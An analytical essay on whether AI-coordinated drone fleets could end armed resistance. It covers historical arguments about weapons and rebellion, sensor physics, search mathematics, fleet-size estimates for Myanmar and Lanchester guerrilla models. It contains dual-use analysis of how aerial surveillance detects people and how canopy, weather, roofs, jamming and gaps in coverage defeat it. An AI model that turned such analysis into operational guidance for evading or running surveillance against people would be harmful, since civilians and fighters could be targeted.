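# Would AI-coordinated drone surveillance end the feasibility of armed resistance?

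## The claim and its premises

Armed resistance is organised violence by a non-state group against a government or an occupier, whatever the merits of its cause. These groups are usually much weaker than the armies they face, and they survive by hiding in forests and mountains or among civilians who look like them. Drones can now film such places for hours, and software can search the video without a large team of analysts. Some writers on AI and power conclude that hiding will stop working and that rebellion will therefore become impossible.

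In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines a swarm of "millions or billions of fully automated armed drones", with a powerful AI steering them locally and a still more powerful one coordinating them across the world. He writes that such a swarm could be "an unbeatable army", able to defeat any military and to suppress dissent at home "by following around every citizen". 80eight's *What the future looks like with AI* quotes a 2024 passage in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected robotic soldiers and police that obey a single leader to leave "no more risk of coups or popular rebellions".

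Both are forecasts. Amodei describes the drones over Ukraine as not yet fully autonomous and "a tiny fraction" of what powerful AI might allow. A rebel group's survival against today's drones therefore does not refute him, but it helps show which parts of the forecast still have to come true.

### From the musket to the swarm

George Orwell raised a similar worry about the atomic bomb in *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in the London weekly Tribune ten weeks after Hiroshima. He started by asking how hard the bomb was to make, a question he thought the newspapers had neglected. As a general rule, he proposed, despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles and hand-grenades democratic ones. In his account,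 the musket made the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could produce it and smugglers could carry it, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence. Orwell thought every later advance had favoured the state, and that the bomb might complete the process by robbing the exploited "of all power to revolt".

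Orwell was wrong about revolt, at least for the next thirty years. The Chinese Communists won their civil war in 1949, and the Vietnamese Communists defeated France and then outlasted a United States that had thousands of nuclear warheads. A nuclear bomb is of little use against fighters whom an army cannot find or cannot separate from the villagers around them. Orwell's rule applied to a simple weapon "so long as there is no answer to it", and he allowed that a new method of fighting that did not need large-scale industry might reverse the trend. Guerrilla war was arguably that method. The claim about drones is more threatening to armed resistance than the one about the bomb because it concerns the ability of guerrillas to hide.

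In 1969 General William Westmoreland, the US Army's chief of staff, predicted in a speech that on future battlefields "enemy forces will be located, tracked, and targeted almost instantaneously" (*Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*). He was extrapolating from Vietnam, where American aircraft dropped about 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the North's supply route through Laos, according to Correll's *Igloo White*. North Vietnam still took Saigon in 1975, but that defeat had many causes and the sensors were crude by present standards, so it proves little about the 2020s. Still, Westmoreland's prediction, like current ones, was based on equipment that already worked.

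The economics writer Noah Smith applied the argument to drones in March 2014 in *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power* (Smith, 2014), which also appeared on the news site Quartz as *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*. In 1400 the dominant fighter was a mounted nobleman who had trained all his life. Once a farmer with a gun and two weeks' training could shoot him off his horse, rulers needed large numbers of ordinary people who were willing to fight. Smith calls this period the Age of the Gun and equates it with "People Power". Tanks and bombers did not end it, because they cost so much that guerrillas with AK-47s could still wear down a rich country. Even Stalin and Mao had to keep some popular support. Smith argued that once autonomous drones cost less than infantry "at any scale", whoever owns them can ignore public opinion for good.

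The historical half of the argument is shaky. Guns dominated European battlefields for well over two centuries before the revolutions of the late 1700s, and in much of Europe kings grew stronger during that time. Smith wrote only that it "might have been the gun" that set people free. But the economic half does not depend on the history, since a ruler who needs fewer people has less reason to please them either way.

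In November 2025, Smith wrote in Noahpinion's *The future of war is the future of society* that Ukraine had "utterly vindicated" his earlier prediction. Drones cause most daily casualties there, and the kill zone, the belt in which they can find and hit most things that move, reaches 20 to 25 kilometres from the front. Ukraine bears out his forecast about infantry on a battlefield between two states that both have drones. The new essay is about how countries should organise for such wars, and it no longer discusses the rebel with a rifle. Smith concedes that the drones still have human pilots, and that jamming has driven some crews to use fibre-optic drones, which unreel a thin control cable behind them. He expects AI to replace the pilots.

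Orwell and Smith disagree. Orwell's rule implies that a cheap drone should help the weak, and there is support for that. The typical weapon of the Ukraine war is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, which is small and cheap. Its pilot watches through its camera and usually crashes it into the target. Small Wars Journal describes it as low-cost precision strike for irregular forces, who seldom had a safe way to destroy armoured vehicles before. A Hoover Institution paper likewise expects cheap, long-range autonomous weapons to make tactical operations against insurgents much harder. This can be reconciled with Smith's view by distinguishing a single drone from a fleet. One drone is a simple weapon in Orwell's sense, but a fleet that watches a whole country continuously, together with its software, radio links and datacentres, is about as complex as any weapon. Much of the dispute is about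 which of the two will matter more in a civil war.

In *Wars of None* (2018), Chris Meserole, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, applied the argument to insurgency, a sustained armed campaign by a non-state group to take power, territory or concessions from a state. He built on the theory in the book *Small Wars, Big Data* that insurgencies are contests over information, because fighters blend into the population and the state can defeat them only if civilians reveal who and where they are. Governments have tried to coax or force that information out of people. Meserole saw a third way, the "big brother" approach, in which cameras, sensors and processing power track everyone and make informants unnecessary. He expected states to gain if AI works best at scale and under central control, and insurgents to gain if AI weapons become cheap and common. His best guess was that both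 would happen, with stronger insurgencies in weak states and less room for them elsewhere.

### The five premises

Taken together, these writers' argument rests on five premises.

1. Coverage: sensors can watch everywhere.
2. Recognition: software can tell fighters from everyone else.
3. Response: a strike or an arrest follows quickly and cheaply.
4. Countermeasures: hiding, jamming and deception fail.
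5. Loyalty: the force no longer depends on people who might refuse orders.

Coverage, Recognition and Response follow what soldiers call the kill chain, the steps from detecting a target through identifying and tracking it to striking it. The chain also depends on the opponent being unable to disrupt it (Countermeasures) and on the state's own personnel not disrupting it themselves (Loyalty).

The claim requires persistent coverage, in which every point of an area is observed again within a short, fixed interval. Repetition matters because a single pass can miss many fighters. Suppose, for illustration, that on each pass a fleet has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a fighter, a 90 per cent chance of recognising the fighter and a 90 per cent chance of striking in time. All three steps then succeed 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and 27 per cent of fighters escape. After three passes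 only 2 per cent are still free, provided that the chance of escaping each pass is independent of the others. That condition fails when fighters have a reliable hiding place. Repeated passes will soon catch someone who escaped by luck, but someone in a cellar is just as invisible on the hundredth pass as on the first.

A fighter can also stay concealed when a camera picks him up, as long as nobody recognises him as a fighter. For Recognition, Amodei imagines an AI that reads a country's communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, so that the state could act before anyone takes up arms. If Recognition fails, the state can still punish whole districts. Meserole faults *Small Wars, Big Data* for passing too quickly over such "brute force" methods, which include mass imprisonment and mass killing. A government that uses them no longer needs good software, but it depends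 even more on Loyalty, because soldiers are more likely to balk at a massacre than at an arrest.

Amodei argues that countermeasures will work only for those with "comparably powerful AI", which ordinary populations will not have. This is plausible for the defences he has in mind, which are rival drones, cyberdefence and some kind of immunity to propaganda. His argument is weaker for tunnels and forest canopy, because they do not depend on software.

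Loyalty matters because autocrats now rely on people to carry out their orders, and people, as Amodei puts it, "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) build wider arguments on the same point. In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (2025), Valentin Weber accepts that AI can make the Communist Party less dependent on police officers, but expects that even in China the inventiveness of a huge population will remain the Party's weak spot.

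### Survival, territorial control and victory

Armed resistance can be "feasible" in three senses: survival, meaning the group continues to exist and attack; territorial control, meaning it holds ground openly; and victory, meaning it achieves its political aim. By December 2001 the Taliban had lost every Afghan city they held, but they survived and kept attacking for two decades under American drones. They took Kabul in August 2021, as the Americans left.

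Militarily weak groups fight irregular wars, in which they avoid open battle and hide in terrain or among civilians. Political scientists distinguish these from two other kinds of civil war. *Does Warfare Matter?* (Balcells and Kalyvas, 2014) defines a conventional war as one in which both sides have heavy weapons and clear front lines, while in a "symmetric nonconventional" war both are poorly armed. It found that irregular wars last significantly longer than the other two kinds, which suggests that weak groups can be hard to defeat even when they hold little territory.

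Drones probably threaten territorial control first. A group that governs a town has checkpoints, vehicles and offices that are easy to see from the air, while a cell of five people in a flat is almost invisible. Losing territory may also matter less than it once did. Brookings' *How technology is transforming crime and terrorism* predicts that violent groups will soon need much less labour and territory to do serious harm. The state doesn't automatically gain the control that rebels lose, either. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) repeats General Matthew Ridgway's warning from the 1950s that reliance on air and sea power leaves a "void of control" that only large numbers of foot soldiers can fill.

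Victory is harder to define because rebels have won in different ways. *The Challenges of Next Gen Insurgency* points out that the Chinese and Vietnamese Communists finished their wars with conventional battles. An army that must gather in the open for its last campaign is more exposed to drones than scattered guerrillas are. Surveillance could prevent that kind of victory but still allow a slower one, in which a foreign power tires of the war and withdraws. Official definitions of insurgency have also moved away from requiring an attempt to overthrow the government. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual described a movement with that aim. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its successor refers to violence "to seize, nullify, or challenge political control of a region", which a group can do for years without coming near the capital.

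According to World Politics Review's *Strategic Horizons*, most insurgents die, suffer defeat or fade away, and advanced surveillance had already made remote areas unsafe for them. A rebel defeat under drones is therefore weak evidence by itself that drones made resistance infeasible. Better evidence would come from comparing how often, and how quickly, similar groups lost with and without drones overhead.

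### What AI adds to a fleet of drones

An FPV drone is a weapon that makes a single short flight. A MALE (medium-altitude, long-endurance) drone, such as the Turkish TB2, is much larger and can observe and strike for many hours. Both can fly without AI, but AI reduces the number of people needed to watch the video, compare it with other reports and decide where each drone goes next. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes the effect on surveillance in general as a "dramatic reduction in the cost and labor" of maintaining it at scale.

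Reading video is the most studied of these jobs. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 150 papers from ten years and divides the work into detecting people, identifying them, and re-identifying the same person in later footage. Re-identification would let a fleet follow someone from one camera to the next.

Software can also combine data from different sensors. A radar track, a radio emission, an engine noise and a blurred image may each be ambiguous alone but clear together. *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (2026) proposes a design that keeps competing interpretations open while the evidence is incomplete, so that the system does not commit to the first plausible one. The paper also notes that swarms depend on robust communication. An opponent can target that communication through electronic warfare, which is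 the jamming, deceiving or locating of an enemy's radio links, navigation signals and sensors. An opponent can also use decoys, or false targets, to mislead the software.

The claim also depends on assigning drones to tasks. A single drone has a short sensing range and limited battery life, according to Rastgoftar's *Distributed Continuous Aerial Surveillance by UAS Swarms Under Formal Mission Specifications* (2026), so continuous surveillance requires a fleet that divides up the area and replaces drones with low batteries without leaving a gap. Researchers have begun to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for this planning. Much of that work has been tested only in simulation. *UAVs Meet Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists simulation as the only validation for COHERENT, EMOS and MultiUAV-Plat, three systems in which a language model plans for a team of machines.

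### What each kind of evidence can show

Recent wars come closest to a direct test, because the people under the drones are trying hard to stay alive. The evidence is messy, though, since both sides publish their successes, several things change at once, and much of the best-documented fighting is between states. No war so far has involved a fleet like the one Amodei describes, so wars can show that a countermeasure works now but not that it always will.

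Statistical studies of many insurgencies reduce the risk of drawing too much from one vivid case, but their data come from conflicts fought with older technology. They also have to separate the effects of surveillance from those of other changes. *International System and Technologies of Rebellion* (Kalyvas and Balcells, 2010) reported a striking decline in irregular wars after the end of the Cold War, but sensors do not explain it, and it began long before armed drones were common.

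The record of surveillance states bears on rebellions that never begin, which battlefield evidence does not cover. But it is hard to determine why people stay quiet. They may expect the cameras to catch them, they may have been frightened by the police long before the cameras arrived, or they may be content enough. Arguments about fully automated force have no real cases to draw on. They can show what would follow if soldiers became unnecessary, and their reasoning can be checked for consistency, but they cannot show how soon that might happen.

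Trials of recognition software measure real error rates, but usually on people who are not trying to fool it. Mathematical models can show how many searchers it takes to find a given number of hidden people, but the results are only as reliable as the assumptions about how both sides move. The foreword to *The War against Trucks*, a US Air Force history of the campaign on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, warns that methods that did brilliantly in tests may fail in combat. It adds that "what fails on one battlefield may succeed years later on another", so neither a successful trial nor failure in one war settles the question.

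Physics gives the firmest answers, but only to the narrowest questions, such as how much detail a lens can resolve from a given height, how a leaf canopy affects infrared light and how long a battery lasts. These answers do not depend on who is fighting or why. Better software can extract more information from an image, but it cannot detect a person who left no trace in it.

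## What airborne sensors can detect and how many drones it takes

The detail in an aerial image depends first of all on the width of the lens. Light spreads a little as it passes through any opening, an effect known as diffraction, so two points on the ground that lie too close together merge into one blur. For a perfect lens, the smallest separation that still shows is

d = 1.22 × λ × R ÷ D

where λ is the wavelength of the light, R the range and D the diameter of the lens, or aperture. Consider a 10 cm lens on a drone 5 km from its target. Visible light has a wavelength of about half a micrometre (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre), which gives a d of about 3 cm. Thermal cameras work with the infrared light that warm bodies give off, often at around 10 micrometres. That is twenty times longer, so d becomes 61 cm, which is wider than a person.

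These are best cases, because shimmering air and vibration blur the image further, and software cannot restore detail that never reached the detector. An operator who wants sharper thermal images has to fly lower or carry a bigger lens. The claim is about drones more than satellites because, by the same formula, a satellite 500 km up would need a mirror about 10 metres across to see 3 cm detail in visible light.

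### How much detail an observer needs

In the 1950s John Johnson, a scientist at the US Army's night-vision laboratory, asked observers to look at military targets and patterns of bars through image intensifiers, which amplify faint light. He found that success with a target depended on how many pairs of bars an observer could distinguish across its critical dimension, usually the smallest one (height for a vehicle, width for a person). *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems* (Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers, 2001) gives the values that the laboratory later used for thermal cameras. An observer needs one bar pair across a target for a 50 per cent chance of detecting it, which means noticing that something of possible military interest is there. The same chance of recognising its class, such as truck or tank, requires four pairs, and identifying the exact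 model requires eight.

These values and the diffraction formula give the greatest distance at which a 10 cm lens could support each task. In the table, d is the width of the narrowest bar pair the lens can separate, and a person is assumed to be 50 cm wide and a truck 2.5 m high.

| Task (50 per cent success) | Bar pairs | Person, thermal | Truck, thermal | Person, visible light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
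| Detect | 1 | 4.1 km | 20 km | 82 km |
| Recognise | 4 | 1.0 km | 5.1 km | 20 km |
| Identify | 8 | 0.5 km | 2.6 km | 10 km |

The atmosphere would shorten the longest of these distances, but the ratios between them hold. At night, a drone can recognise a truck from five times the distance at which it can recognise a person.

The Johnson criteria are rough. In *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, Sjaardema, Smith and Birch judge that the original version no longer reflects current research, and note that later models add factors such as weather and scene content. Johnson's numbers can be too strict, since a warm body can show up as a bright dot even when the lens cannot resolve its shape. But they also make sensors look more reliable than they are. Ratches and colleagues explain that the field trials behind the later values produced very few false alarms because observers were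 ordered to respond only when they were very confident.

"Recognise" here means telling a person from a truck, which is much less than the Recognition premise requires. To tell a fighter from a farmer, an observer might look for a rifle, though a camera can't show one hidden under a coat at any resolution. If the rifle is 6 cm across at its widest point, fitting four bar pairs across it requires resolving detail of 1.5 cm, which at 5 km takes a lens 20 cm across in full daylight.

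### Wide views and detailed ones

However good the lens, a camera's detector has a limited number of pixels, so an operator must choose between a sharp view of a small area and a coarse view of a large one. The Predator, the drone that American forces flew over Afghanistan and Iraq, had this limitation, according to *A next-generation system enables persistent surveillance of wide areas*. The article describes ARGUS-IS, a camera built to avoid this trade-off by combining 368 imaging chips of five megapixels each. Covering one square kilometre at 15 cm per pixel takes more than 44 million pixels, so the camera's 1.8 billion are enough for about 40 km².

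Engineers call this wide-area motion imagery, and the US Air Force used it in war under the name Gorgon Stare. The first version covered a 4 km by 4 km square. The general in charge of Air Force surveillance, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, described this area as "an entire village or a small town". The second version covered 10 km by 10 km, at a lower frame rate than ordinary video. FlightGlobal reported in 2014 that the second version was in service and that a single MQ-9 Reaper, a MALE drone, could use it to monitor 100 km² for several hours.

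Recognising a person takes four bar pairs across the body, and each pair needs at least two pixels. For someone 50 cm wide, that means eight pixels, each about 6 cm wide. At 15 cm per pixel, the same person is about three pixels wide, which is enough to detect but not to recognise. If the ARGUS-IS camera spread its 1.8 billion pixels over 100 km², each would be about 24 cm wide and the person would span only two. At the 6 cm needed for recognition, the camera covers only 7 km².

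Sending the pictures to the ground is harder still. The camera produces more than 27 billion pixels a second, according to sUAS News' *Autonomous Real-time Ground Ubiquitous Surveillance* (2010), while its data link carries 274 million bits a second, or about one bit for every hundred pixels. The system therefore processes the imagery on board and sends down only what users ask for, which is at least 65 small video windows that together hold about 1 per cent of the full picture. It also automatically detects moving objects across the entire view, but only if they are the size of a vehicle, so someone on foot appears in the video only if an analyst has already chosen to look there.

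This is the bottleneck that AI could ease most. ARGUS-IS dates from around 2008, and processors have improved greatly since. If a drone's onboard software could reliably pick out people, the drone would need to transmit only each person's position and a small picture of them.

### Heat, cloud and radar

A thermal camera shows a person only when the person's surface is warmer or cooler than the background. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2016), in *Target Detection over the Diurnal Cycle Using a Multispectral Infrared Sensor*, describe thermal crossover, the period when target and background give off such similar radiation that the contrast disappears. It normally happens twice a day, because the ground warms and cools at a different rate from the target, but sun, cloud, rain and fog can cause it at any hour. The problem is worse from the air. *Assessing thermal imagery integration into object detection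 methods on air-based collection platforms* notes that a camera on the ground often views its target against a dark horizon, while a drone's camera views it against warm earth.

*Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (Burke, Rashman and colleagues, 2018) measured how the time of day affects a drone's ability to detect people with a thermal camera. To test a way of catching poachers, the researchers flew a drone at 70 and 100 metres over students standing or sitting in open woodland in Tanzania. Simple software searched the video for small hot patches. On the one mid-afternoon flight it found 3 of 23 people, or 13 per cent, and flagged 187 objects at 70 metres to find them. It found between 28 and 73 per cent of people in the evenings and between 77 and 100 per cent in the early mornings. Hot ground, sun-warmed rocks and reflective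 branches caused most of the errors.

The percentages are a rough guide, because there were only seven flights and nobody recorded the weather. Modern software would surely discard more of the rocks, but it might not find the missing students, since people couldn't see some of them in the same footage.

Crossover has partial remedies. Two materials at the same temperature can radiate differently at particular wavelengths, so Zhao and colleagues put five narrow-band filters in front of an infrared detector and watched metal and wooden plates for 24 hours. The filters restored contrast that the ordinary infrared camera had lost. But the plates were only about 100 metres away, the researchers had picked a day with a favourable forecast, and the method works best when the operator already knows which wavelengths distinguish the target. Adding a visible-light camera also helps in daylight.

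Cloud and fog are harder to overcome because their water droplets scatter visible light and absorb or scatter thermal infrared. A thick layer blocks both. Rain also weakens the signal, and it cools and wets surfaces until they look alike to a thermal camera. A drone can fly below the cloud, but the same lens then covers a narrower strip of ground, and people are more likely to hear the drone or hit it.

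Radar works at night and through cloud because it illuminates the ground with its own microwaves, which pass through cloud. In synthetic-aperture radar, an aircraft sends out microwave pulses as it flies, and a computer combines the echoes from a long stretch of the flight path as if the antenna were as long as that stretch. The resolution in distance is c ÷ 2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, the spread of frequencies in each pulse. A bandwidth of one gigahertz gives a resolution of 15 cm at both 5 km and 50 km.

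Radar wavelengths that penetrate foliage well make fine resolution harder to achieve. Microwaves a few centimetres long pass through cloud, but foliage scatters them. Waves about a metre long get through leaves much better, but radars at those frequencies have less bandwidth, which limits their resolution. A bandwidth of 200 megahertz gives a resolution of 75 cm. Tree trunks also produce echoes at these longer wavelengths. A person reflects radar weakly at any of these wavelengths, and someone who walks during the measurement appears as a smear across the image.

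Movement can also help identify what a radar has detected. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) describes how the International Ice Patrol, whose airborne radar detects both ships and icebergs, tells them apart without anyone having to see them, by working out the course and speed of each echo from overlapping passes. A radar that tracks moving vehicles on land can support the same kind of inference, for example by flagging a convoy that leaves the road at night. This works less well for people on foot, who move slowly and much like the civilians around them.

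### Leaves, roofs and streets

All of this assumes a clear line of sight. *At the Other Side of the Hill* (Garnier and Néron-Bancel, 2024), a study for the French institute Ifri, ranks airspace as the most transparent environment and land as a highly opaque one. On land, vegetation, terrain and buildings block the view, and constant human activity changes the scene and fills it with irrelevant movement. A man walking down a road therefore usually doesn't stand out the way an aircraft in an empty sky does.

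Foresters estimate how much ground shows through a canopy from its leaf area index, L, the number of square metres of leaf above each square metre of ground. If the leaves lie at random, the chance that a vertical line of sight reaches the ground is about e^(−L/2). A dense broadleaf forest might have an L of 5, which gives 8 per cent. At 45 degrees the line crosses about 1.4 times as much foliage, and the chance falls to 3 per cent. These figures are approximate because real leaves grow in clumps and leave larger gaps, but the trend is right. Doull, Chalmers and colleagues (2021) found in *An Evaluation of the Factors Affecting ‘Poacher’ Detection with Drones* that detection fell as vegetation cover rose.

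If each look has an 8 per cent chance of a clear line of sight, thirty independent looks would in principle give a 92 per cent chance of at least one. The looks are independent only if the drone keeps finding new angles or the person keeps moving. Each successful look shows a fragment no bigger than the gap, and that fragment could be a person's shoulder, a goat or a sunlit branch.

In towns, buildings block a drone's view of the ground, as leaves do in forests. If a street is 10 metres wide and runs between buildings 15 metres high, a drone off to one side cannot see any of the roadway when its line of sight tilts more than 34 degrees from the vertical. At an altitude of 5 km, that happens once the drone is more than about 3.3 km to the side. A single drone high above the centre of a city will therefore be unable to see some streets towards the edges of its view, and covering them takes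 more drones, even if one camera's nominal footprint includes the whole city.

Roofs and soil completely block both visible light and thermal infrared. A thermal image of a house shows the temperature of its outer surface, and a camera above a tunnel covered by a few metres of earth cannot measure even that. But people have to enter and leave, so a fleet that watched every doorway without a break could follow each person in and out without seeing through the roof. This is the best reason to take persistent coverage seriously, but any gaps in coverage would have to be very short. Someone walking at 5 km/h can cover more than 800 metres in a ten-minute gap and could then be anywhere within an area of about 2 km². In a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, about 20,000 others live in that area. Following someone through a crowd takes a nearly continuous view, or software that can re-identify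 the person later.

### The random search formula

The mathematics for working out how long a search takes comes from the Second World War, when a US Navy research group was looking for an efficient way to find submarines, according to *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026). Rescue services still use it. The US Coast Guard manual, which draws mainly on the work of B. O. Koopman, derives the basic formula as follows.

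A target sits still somewhere in an area A, and every spot is equally likely. A drone flies at speed v for a time t, so its path has length vt. It always detects the target if the target lies within a strip, or swath, of width W centred on the path, and never detects it outside the strip. Now cut the path into n short pieces and scatter them over the area independently of one another. Each piece sweeps an area of Wvt/n, so it has a chance of Wvt/(nA) of catching the target and a chance of 1 − Wvt/(nA) of missing it. The search fails only if every piece misses, and the probability of that is

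(1 − Wvt/(nA))ⁿ

As n grows, this approaches e^(−Wvt/A). The probability of finding the target is therefore

P = 1 − exp(−Wvt/A)

Wvt/A is the coverage, the total area swept divided by the area to search. At a coverage of 1, the drone has swept an area equal to the search area, but it has covered some places more than once and missed others, so P is 63 per cent.

Suppose a drone with a swath of 0.5 km flies at 70 km/h over a district of 1,000 km². In 24 hours it sweeps 840 km², so the coverage is 0.84 and the chance of finding a target that is always visible, like a checkpoint or a parked truck, is 57 per cent. If the target is in the open only a tenth of the time, like a small group that stays mostly indoors, and its appearances are unrelated to the drone's passes, the effective coverage drops to 0.084 and the chance to 8 per cent. Reaching a 95 per cent chance takes between three and four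 days for the always-visible target and about 36 days for the other. This gap is another reason to expect drone surveillance to weaken an armed group's control of territory before it threatens the group's survival.

Searching in perfectly spaced parallel sweeps, rather than at random, would raise the 57 per cent chance of discovery to 84 per cent. For the target that is rarely exposed, the chance would rise only from 8.1 to 8.4 per cent. Even spacing helps by avoiding repeat passes over the same ground, but few of those passes are wasted when most would miss the target anyway. The U.S. Coast Guard manual gives a similar result for weak sensors. At a coverage of 1, a perfect sensor in parallel sweeps finds everything, but one with only a 25 per cent chance of detection on each look finds 68 per cent, barely more than random search.

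The manual treats random search as the minimum to expect from an organised search, unless the search makes a systematic error, such as flying a pattern meant for a stationary object when the object is drifting. A fighter who hears the drones and moves accordingly creates this kind of error, so the true odds of detection may be lower than for a random search.

A poor sensor reduces W, the effective swath. If the camera detects only 13 per cent of the people it passes over, as on the Tanzanian afternoon flight, W shrinks from 500 metres to 65 and the chance of finding the always-visible target falls from 57 per cent to 10. Ten drones provide ten times the coverage of one. With the full 500-metre swath, they would be almost certain to find the always-visible target within a day, and would have a 57 per cent chance of finding the one that is only sometimes exposed. In principle, a large enough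 fleet can find anyone who is sometimes exposed.

### A fleet for Myanmar

We can use the same drone to estimate the fleet needed to watch a whole country. Myanmar, where a civil war followed the 2021 military coup, covers about 676,000 km². One drone sweeps 35 km² an hour, or 5.8 km² in ten minutes, so viewing every point in the country once every ten minutes takes about 116,000 drones in the air, even if their sweeps never overlap. If a third of the fleet can fly at any moment while the rest recharge or are being repaired, the state needs about 350,000 drones. The total depends heavily on how often the state wants to view each point.

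| Time between looks | Drones in the air | Fleet if a third fly at once |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 800 | 2,400 |
| 1 hour | 19,300 | 58,000 |
| 10 minutes | 116,000 | 350,000 |
| 1 minute | 1.2 million | 3.5 million |

These are large fleets, but industry already produces drones on this scale. Ukrainian officials said their country made more than two million in 2024, and they planned for about twice as many in 2025. Most were FPV drones, which could not do this job. A drone that can photograph a strip half a kilometre wide for hours costs more and is harder to make. Still, 350,000 of them is well within what a major industrial power could build in a few years, so the size of the fleet alone does not rule out covering a country with drones.

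Large drones could watch all of Myanmar continuously, which would solve the problem of following people between looks. At 100 km² each, this would take about 6,800 Reapers with Gorgon Stare in the air. If a third of the fleet could fly at once, the fleet would need about 20,000 aircraft. No air force has close to that many, and each costs tens of millions of dollars. People would also appear only as smudges. ARGUS-IS provides the 6 cm resolution needed for recognition, but each sensor covers only 7 km², so about 96,000 drones would have to be in the air at once.

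The estimate for small drones favours surveillance in several ways. It counts a point as covered when a drone has flown over it, though forest, which can hide people from the air, covers roughly two-fifths of Myanmar. Even in open country, a drone passes only once every ten minutes, so someone who crosses a field in three minutes has a 30 per cent chance of being there when one does. Over five such crossings, the chance that a drone passes during at least one rises to 83 per cent, which is a serious risk for anyone who has to move regularly. Even then, the software may not be able to identify what it saw from a single glimpse.

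Night and weather raise the number further. Covering a 0.5 km swath at 6 cm per pixel requires a camera 8,000 pixels across, which is realistic for visible light. The thermal camera in the Tanzanian trial was 640 pixels across and covered a strip only 82 metres wide from a height of 100 metres. At that width, the ten-minute fleet would need about 700,000 drones in the air after dark. Bigger thermal detectors would reduce that figure but cost more. Myanmar's monsoon lasts from about May to October. Heavy rain or strong wind keeps many small drones on the ground, and heavy rain also obscures their cameras' view.

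A modest radio link can carry each drone's images after compression. Photographing the whole country at 6 cm per pixel every ten minutes produces nearly 290 billion pixels a second, about as much as eleven ARGUS-IS cameras. Divided among 116,000 drones, that is 2.5 million pixels a second each. But the links have to work everywhere at once, including in mountains without phone masts. Garnier and Néron-Bancel note that the drone video over Ukraine would be unusable without the Starlink satellite network, and that an enemy can reduce what arrives at the end by hitting only one part of the chain of sensors, networks and command posts. Processing images on board reduces the amount of data to send, but a drone still has to report what it finds.

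The same study cites a 2023 estimate that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month, more than half of them to Russian anti-drone systems such as jammers. That is 120,000 a year, or about a third of the imagined fleet. Few rebel groups could match the Russian army's equipment, so combat losses in a civil war would probably be lower. Ordinary wear might well use up more drones. With 116,000 drones always in the air, the fleet would fly about a billion hours a year. If each airframe lasted 1,000 hours, the state would have to replace a million every year. At an assumed $10,000 each, the replacements would cost $10 billion a year, which the United States or China could afford but Myanmar could not.

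The fleet also needs people or machines to maintain it. If each flight lasts two hours, the fleet makes 1.4 million launches a day, or 16 every second. Each drone needs a charged battery and a safe place to land, in territory that the government may not hold. Automated charging stations could do much of this work, but someone must guard and repair them. If one technician could maintain 20 drones, the fleet would need 17,500 technicians, and the Loyalty premise would depend on them as well as on the soldiers the drones had replaced. Money is a constraint even for rich states. Garnier and Néron-Bancel warn that the cost of seeing everything could leave an army a "mere spectator of the battlefield", with too little money to act on what it sees.

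But a government would seldom need to watch the whole country equally. Search theory supports looking hardest where the target is most likely to be. Observing all of a contested 5,000 km² district every ten minutes takes about 860 drones in the air, or some 2,600 in total, which many governments could field. The government needs other information, such as informants' reports, intercepted calls or the pattern of recent attacks, to choose the right district and to know when the fighters have left it.

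## Mathematical models of hidden fighters

The search formula gives the odds of finding a fighter, but not how finding him affects a war. Military analysts study that effect with equations that calculate how quickly two forces shrink as they shoot at each other. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published the best-known early set in 1916, with air combat in mind.

Lanchester distinguished aimed fire from unaimed fire. A soldier who can see his enemies hits them at a steady rate, because after each hit he turns to the next one. A soldier who fires blindly into a wood hits fewer people as the wood empties. MacKay (2005) shows in *Lanchester combat models* that when both sides aim, each side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its size, so a force twice as large wins even against opponents who are three times as effective. With unaimed fire, strength rises only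 in proportion to size.

### Deitchman's guerrilla model

In *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962), the American defence analyst Seymour Deitchman gave one kind of fire to each side. Guerrillas in ambush aim at soldiers they can see, and the soldiers fire back at an area where guerrillas might be. If R is the number of regular soldiers and G the number of guerrillas, then

dR/dt = −gG

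dG/dt = −kRG

Here g is the number of soldiers each guerrilla puts out of action per day, and k measures how well the soldiers' unaimed fire works. Dividing one equation by the other removes time, and integrating the result shows that gG − kR²/2 keeps the same value throughout the fight. If that value is positive at the start, the regulars run out first. The guerrillas therefore win if

gG > kR²/2

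Now suppose that surveillance makes every guerrilla visible. The soldiers can aim too, so the guerrillas fall at a rate of rR, where r is the number each soldier removes per day. Both sides now follow Lanchester's square rule, and the guerrillas win only if

gG² > rR²

If an army has 1,000 soldiers and g and r are both 0.01, anyone who can see the enemy removes one opponent every 100 days. With k at 0.000002, hidden guerrillas would need more than 100 fighters to win, because kR²/2 is 1 and dividing that by 0.01 gives 100. Visible guerrillas would need more than 1,000.

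A force of 500 fighters lies between those thresholds. While hidden, it destroys the army in 232 days and has 400 fighters left. Once it is visible, the army destroys it in 55 days and loses only 134 soldiers.

The value of k equals r divided by 5,000, as if the soldiers were firing at random into a town of 5,000 people and hitting guerrillas only by chance. Kress (2014) writes the model this way in *Analytic Modeling of Insurgencies*, where the guerrillas' "signature" is their share of the population. In a town of 50,000, the threshold for hidden guerrillas drops to just over ten. Taken literally, this would mean that eleven people can beat an army, which is absurd. Even in the model, their victory would take decades, and the army would change its methods long before then.

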